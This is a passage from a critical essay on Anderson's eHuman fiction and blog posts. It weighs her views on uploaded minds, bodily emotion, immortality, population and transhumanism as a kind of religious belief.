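Anderson's other doubts about eHumans came from trying to write scenes for them. In *In Defense of the Senses* she says an eHuman who meets the girl of his dreams feels the same emotions as anyone else, but without the racing heart or sweaty palms. It isn't obvious that he could feel them without those bodily changes. William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is largely the feeling of such changes, so fear without a pounding heart or shallow breathing would hardly be fear. James probably went too far, since people with high spinal injuries lose much of their bodily feeling and still report strong emotions. But an upload need not lack bodily feeling. Chalmers allows his an artificial or virtual body, and engineers who could copy a brain could presumably give it a heartbeat too, so Adam has no butterflies in his stomach because his designers left them out.

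She also suspects that we can't remove pain and keep joy. As evidence, she says that most people who take drugs for depression or anxiety complain of losing happiness and desire as well. Many people on antidepressants do complain of emotional blunting, but "most" is too strong, and depression itself dulls pleasure.

Anderson says she will stay in her own body, dancing and riding roller coasters, until the natural end of her days. She mentions the 2045 Initiative, a group that planned to move personalities into avatars by 2030 and holograms by 2045, and remarks that 2045 isn't too far off. But a few paragraphs later she says immortality is many decades away. Her second estimate looks more accurate, since 2030 is close and nobody lives in an avatar yet.

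In *Sex in the eHuman City* she considers a milder form of immortality, an implant that people take at thirty to stop ageing. They would keep their bodies, but she wonders who would still promise to stay together until death, and what we would do about children. Children would be a large problem, because about 130 million babies are born each year. If births continued at that rate and deaths stopped, a population of eight billion would double in roughly sixty years. In the novel, nobody is born. *Celebrating the Holidays...Forever* adds that our festivals follow the seasons and the cycle of birth and death. She guesses that immortals would celebrate something else but says she doesn't know what.

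Anderson is open to longer life. In one post, she recalls almost asking aloud at a supermarket checkout whether death is "something to be solved", but she also calls a genetic cure for ageing "A true gift of health to humanity". Her hope that researchers can switch off a single ageing gene is too simple, because many genes affect ageing. She becomes suspicious only of the networked implant, because of the power it would give its supplier.

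### Belief

Two pieces that might say more about Anderson's beliefs, "I'm a Believer" and a review of Zoltan Istvan's novel *The Transhumanist Wager*, survive only as titles on the Lifeboat Foundation list. The IEET published a *Book Review* of Istvan's novel in August 2013, but it is by Chris T. Armstrong, a self-described serious transhumanist who says he loves the book.

Religious themes were present at Transhuman Visions, a San Francisco conference of about 300 people that Green reported on. The first speaker, Roen Horn, used Christian imagery while arguing that people who want immortality can't count on God and must achieve it themselves. Istvan suggested that speaking against transhumanism might be a crime, because it would lead to many deaths. Green thought this kind of reasoning was dangerous because, if utopia is infinitely good, any finite harm on the way to it looks negligible,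 and people can use it to justify anything.

Meghan O'Gieblyn, a writer and former Christian, says in WNYC Studios' *The Fraught Promise of Salvation Through Technology* that transhumanism offered her nearly everything her faith once had, including a perfected body and the resurrection of the dead. She was slow to notice the similarity because most transhumanists call themselves atheists. *There and Back Again*, a study of science fiction and popular science, argues that novels such as Charles Stross's *Accelerando* now encourage belief in this kind of salvation.

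*eHuman Dawn* doesn't fit that pattern well. In its opening, humanity "took a bite from the apple of immortality". Anderson presents this as a fall, even though her apple takes away the death that the forbidden fruit brings in Genesis. Jumping is closer to reincarnation, in which a being starts again without remembering its earlier life. Believers generally think that something carries on without the memories, so they would tell Adam that his friends who Jumped are still alive. Anderson returned to the idea in a later romance, *It Takes Two*, which Audible describes as having a reincarnation twist.

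*The Web of Life* is her most openly spiritual post. It starts from the saying "As it is above, so it is below", which she takes to mean that all things are linked and that when one suffers, all suffer. She quotes Deepak Chopra and his co-writers, who hold that we live in a living universe and that dissenters must prove otherwise. They put the burden of proof on the wrong side. She also quotes Charles Eisenstein's claim that autoimmune disease is our confusion about self and other, expressed in the body, but this is a metaphor and doesn't explain why anyone gets ill.

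Her ecological point is sounder, and she could have used it against uploading. People depend on soil, insects, rain and one another, and they often notice this only when something fails. An eHuman needs no food, but he depends entirely on one electrical grid, which the World Government can turn off, whereas a farmer who loses one crop may have another.

Anderson comes closest to a spiritual programme in the common-sense post. She asks readers to imagine machines and people living in harmony, and suggests that we learn to live in harmony "with ourselves, each other, and the world we live in" before we create the machines. She doesn't say how we would know we were ready, or what should happen if one company decided not to wait.
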